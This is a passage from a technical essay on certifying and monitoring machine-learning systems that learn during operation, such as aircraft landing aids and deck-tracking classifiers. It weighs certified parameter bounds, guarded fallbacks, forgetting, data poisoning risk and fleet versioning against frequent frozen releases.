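The guarantee covers only the original data distribution, so it limits forgetting but does not ensure that the model learns the new conditions well. After a concept shift, it can even prevent the model from adapting fully. Suppose that the right answer to a yes-or-no question reverses for 5% of inputs, and that the box guarantees at most 2% errors by the old answers. Every version of the model in the box will then be wrong on at least 3% of inputs by the new answers.

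The guaranteed error rate is also only an average. If 5% of the original pictures show low sun, a limit of 2% would allow a version that fails on 40% of those low-sun pictures. Engineers could compute a separate box for each condition and keep only the overlap, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do for successive tasks, but this would leave less room to learn.

Limited room to learn was already a problem in their experiments. They divided handwritten digits into five pairs and trained a small network on one pair after another. The method was competitive with existing ways of reducing forgetting. Of those, only an earlier interval method certified anything, and its guarantees were weaker. But in a test where the network had to distinguish all the digits seen so far, it correctly identified only 20% of the second pair after learning inside an ordinary box. When the researchers used a sample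 of the second pair to shape the box in advance, accuracy on that pair rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points over 15 runs. Engineers who had such a sample of future conditions could also use it to train an ordinary replacement.

The limits also become looser with every layer, which can leave the early layers of a deep network almost frozen. In the tests on photographs and text, the researchers adapted only a small classifier at the end of a fixed network. For text, they trained the classifier to recognise hate speech in one dataset and then updated it on five others. It often kept a substantial guaranteed accuracy on the first dataset, sometimes by giving up a little accuracy on the new one. Updating only the final classifier couldn't help a runway detector whose early layers fail to pick up the runway in glare.

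### A framework that replaces its own networks

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Navy framework meant for tracking aircraft on ships' decks. Several networks classify each image, and another component combines their answers using measures of trust, such as how closely the image resembles each network's training data. A monitor compares these measures with the requirements and can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down.

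Each network has a reserved set of parameters and a second set that trains on incoming images. The second set replaces the reserved one only if it meets the safety and performance standards. The reserved set must also have failed those standards, unless the designers allow a better set to replace one that still meets them. Designers can also require a person to approve each replacement, which makes the framework more like a series of frozen releases prepared on board than continuous learning.

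Goodman and colleagues tested the framework on small pictures of rotated digits. A network trained on rotations of 0 to 10 degrees classified all the test pictures correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining helped when the rotation changed slowly and made no significant difference when it changed quickly. The paper gives 10 degrees per step for the fast change and 5 to 20 for the slow one, so it is unclear how much the speeds differed. Each result is an average of three runs. The framework also includes a predictor, which simulates likely future data, and a certifier, which estimates when the system will fail. Neither has been tested, so the evidence covers monitoring and retraining but not certification.

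The labels are the weakest part of the system. It can't measure its accuracy on live images, so it relies on trust scores and adds the images it classifies confidently to its training data, with its own predictions as labels. If a 6 turned slowly through 180 degrees, a system that followed it successfully would still call it a 6 at the end, when it looks like a 9, and might then misread an ordinary 9 with full confidence.

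### A guard around the learner

Run-time assurance, in which a verified fallback takes over from a misbehaving function, can in principle work whether or not that function learns. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) combine this idea with assurance cases that engineers keep updating with evidence from operation. Under their proposal, engineers might need to reassess only the updated component, provided it still meets the same written requirements at its boundary with the rest of the system. This is a research agenda, and they acknowledge that someone still has to work out the rules for deciding which evidence remains valid after a change.

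Learning also makes a guard harder to evaluate. Suppose a guard catches half of the approved detector's errors. After the detector changes, it will make different errors, and the guard may catch fewer of them. Engineers can avoid this problem if the guard checks something other than the detector's output, such as the aircraft's height above the ground, and its fallback works without the detector. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance on assuring AI in operation is still vague.

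### Forgetting, bad data and thousands of versions

A system that learns quickly from new examples also tends to forget old ones quickly. Suppose each new example moves a setting 1% of the way towards the value that suits that example. After 100 examples, earlier learning keeps only 37% of its influence on the setting, and after 500 it keeps less than 1%. If the landing aid learned from one picture per approach, a winter of 100 approaches would erase most of what it had learned in summer.

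The same arithmetic applies to false data. If the aid learned from every picture, at ten pictures a second, someone could move the setting 63% of the way to a false value by keeping a misleading pattern in front of the camera for ten seconds. A frozen model would be affected only while the pattern was in the picture. Slower learning reduces both problems, but it gives up some of the speed that was the reason for learning in operation.

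Aircraft that learn separately also come to differ from one another. If 1,000 aircraft each make 200 approaches a year and update their models after every approach, the fleet will use about 200,000 versions of the model a year, each for a single approach. A year without failures would be evidence about the learning procedure under that year's conditions, but almost none about any one version. Engineers who found a fault in one aircraft wouldn't know which others had it. Sharing updates would keep the aircraft alike, but one aircraft's bad data could affect the whole fleet.

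Accident investigators may also find that the version they need no longer exists. The X-15 did not have this problem because NASA recorded its changing gains, which researchers could still analyse decades later. A network with 10 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 40 megabytes. Saving a copy for each of 200 approaches a year would take 8 gigabytes, which is easy to store. If the network changed with each of the 1,590 pictures in an approach, saving every version would take about 64 gigabytes per approach. A recorder could save the pictures and the starting parameters instead, but investigators could recreate the later versions only if the learning was deterministic.

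### Online learning against frequent releases

Supporters of online learning can point to its faster response and its fit to local conditions. The speed advantage is small when drift is slow. If a frozen model's error grows by 0.5 percentage points a year and a new release arrives every week, being out of date adds an average of 0.005 points, which is the most that instant learning could save. If drift were 100 times as fast, instant learning would save at most half a point.

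Authorities don't approve aircraft models weekly, so a fairer comparison may be with a year-old release. But online learning avoids the delay of assurance only by using versions that nobody has assured. If engineers could certify a large enough range of parameter values, they could use it to speed up offline releases too.

Online learning also has to wait for correct answers. When those take 90 days to arrive, as they can in a hospital, a week of testing adds little to the delay.

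Local fit doesn't require online learning either, since users can tune a model before they start using it, as hospitals do with Epic's second sepsis model. A frozen system can also respond to any condition that it measures or that a person enters. In the other two X-15s, for example, the pilot selected the gains. Adaptation improved some aspects of the aircraft's handling, but these two made 134 of the programme's 199 flights without it.

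### When there is no time for a release

Online learning would be necessary only if conditions changed faster than engineers could release an updated model, the changes were ones they could not have prepared for, and no fallback was good enough. The system would also need prompt, reliable feedback to learn from.

The best candidate for learning in operation is probably an aircraft damaged in flight. If part of the tail jams, the aircraft may respond differently within a second, and its sensors immediately measure the change. In the 2000s, NASA tested this with a modified F-15 whose controls included a neural network that adapted in flight. When engineers held one tail surface still to imitate a failure, adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but with it the pilot's corrections tended to set off oscillations in roll.

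Even when an aircraft is damaged, a frozen controller designed to tolerate many kinds of failure might do well enough, so the need for online learning is plausible but not established. That need would also have to be strong enough to justify the risk that the controller adapts wrongly while the pilot is already dealing with an emergency. The case for online learning is much weaker for the landing aid, which lacks prompt feedback and already has an adequate fallback.
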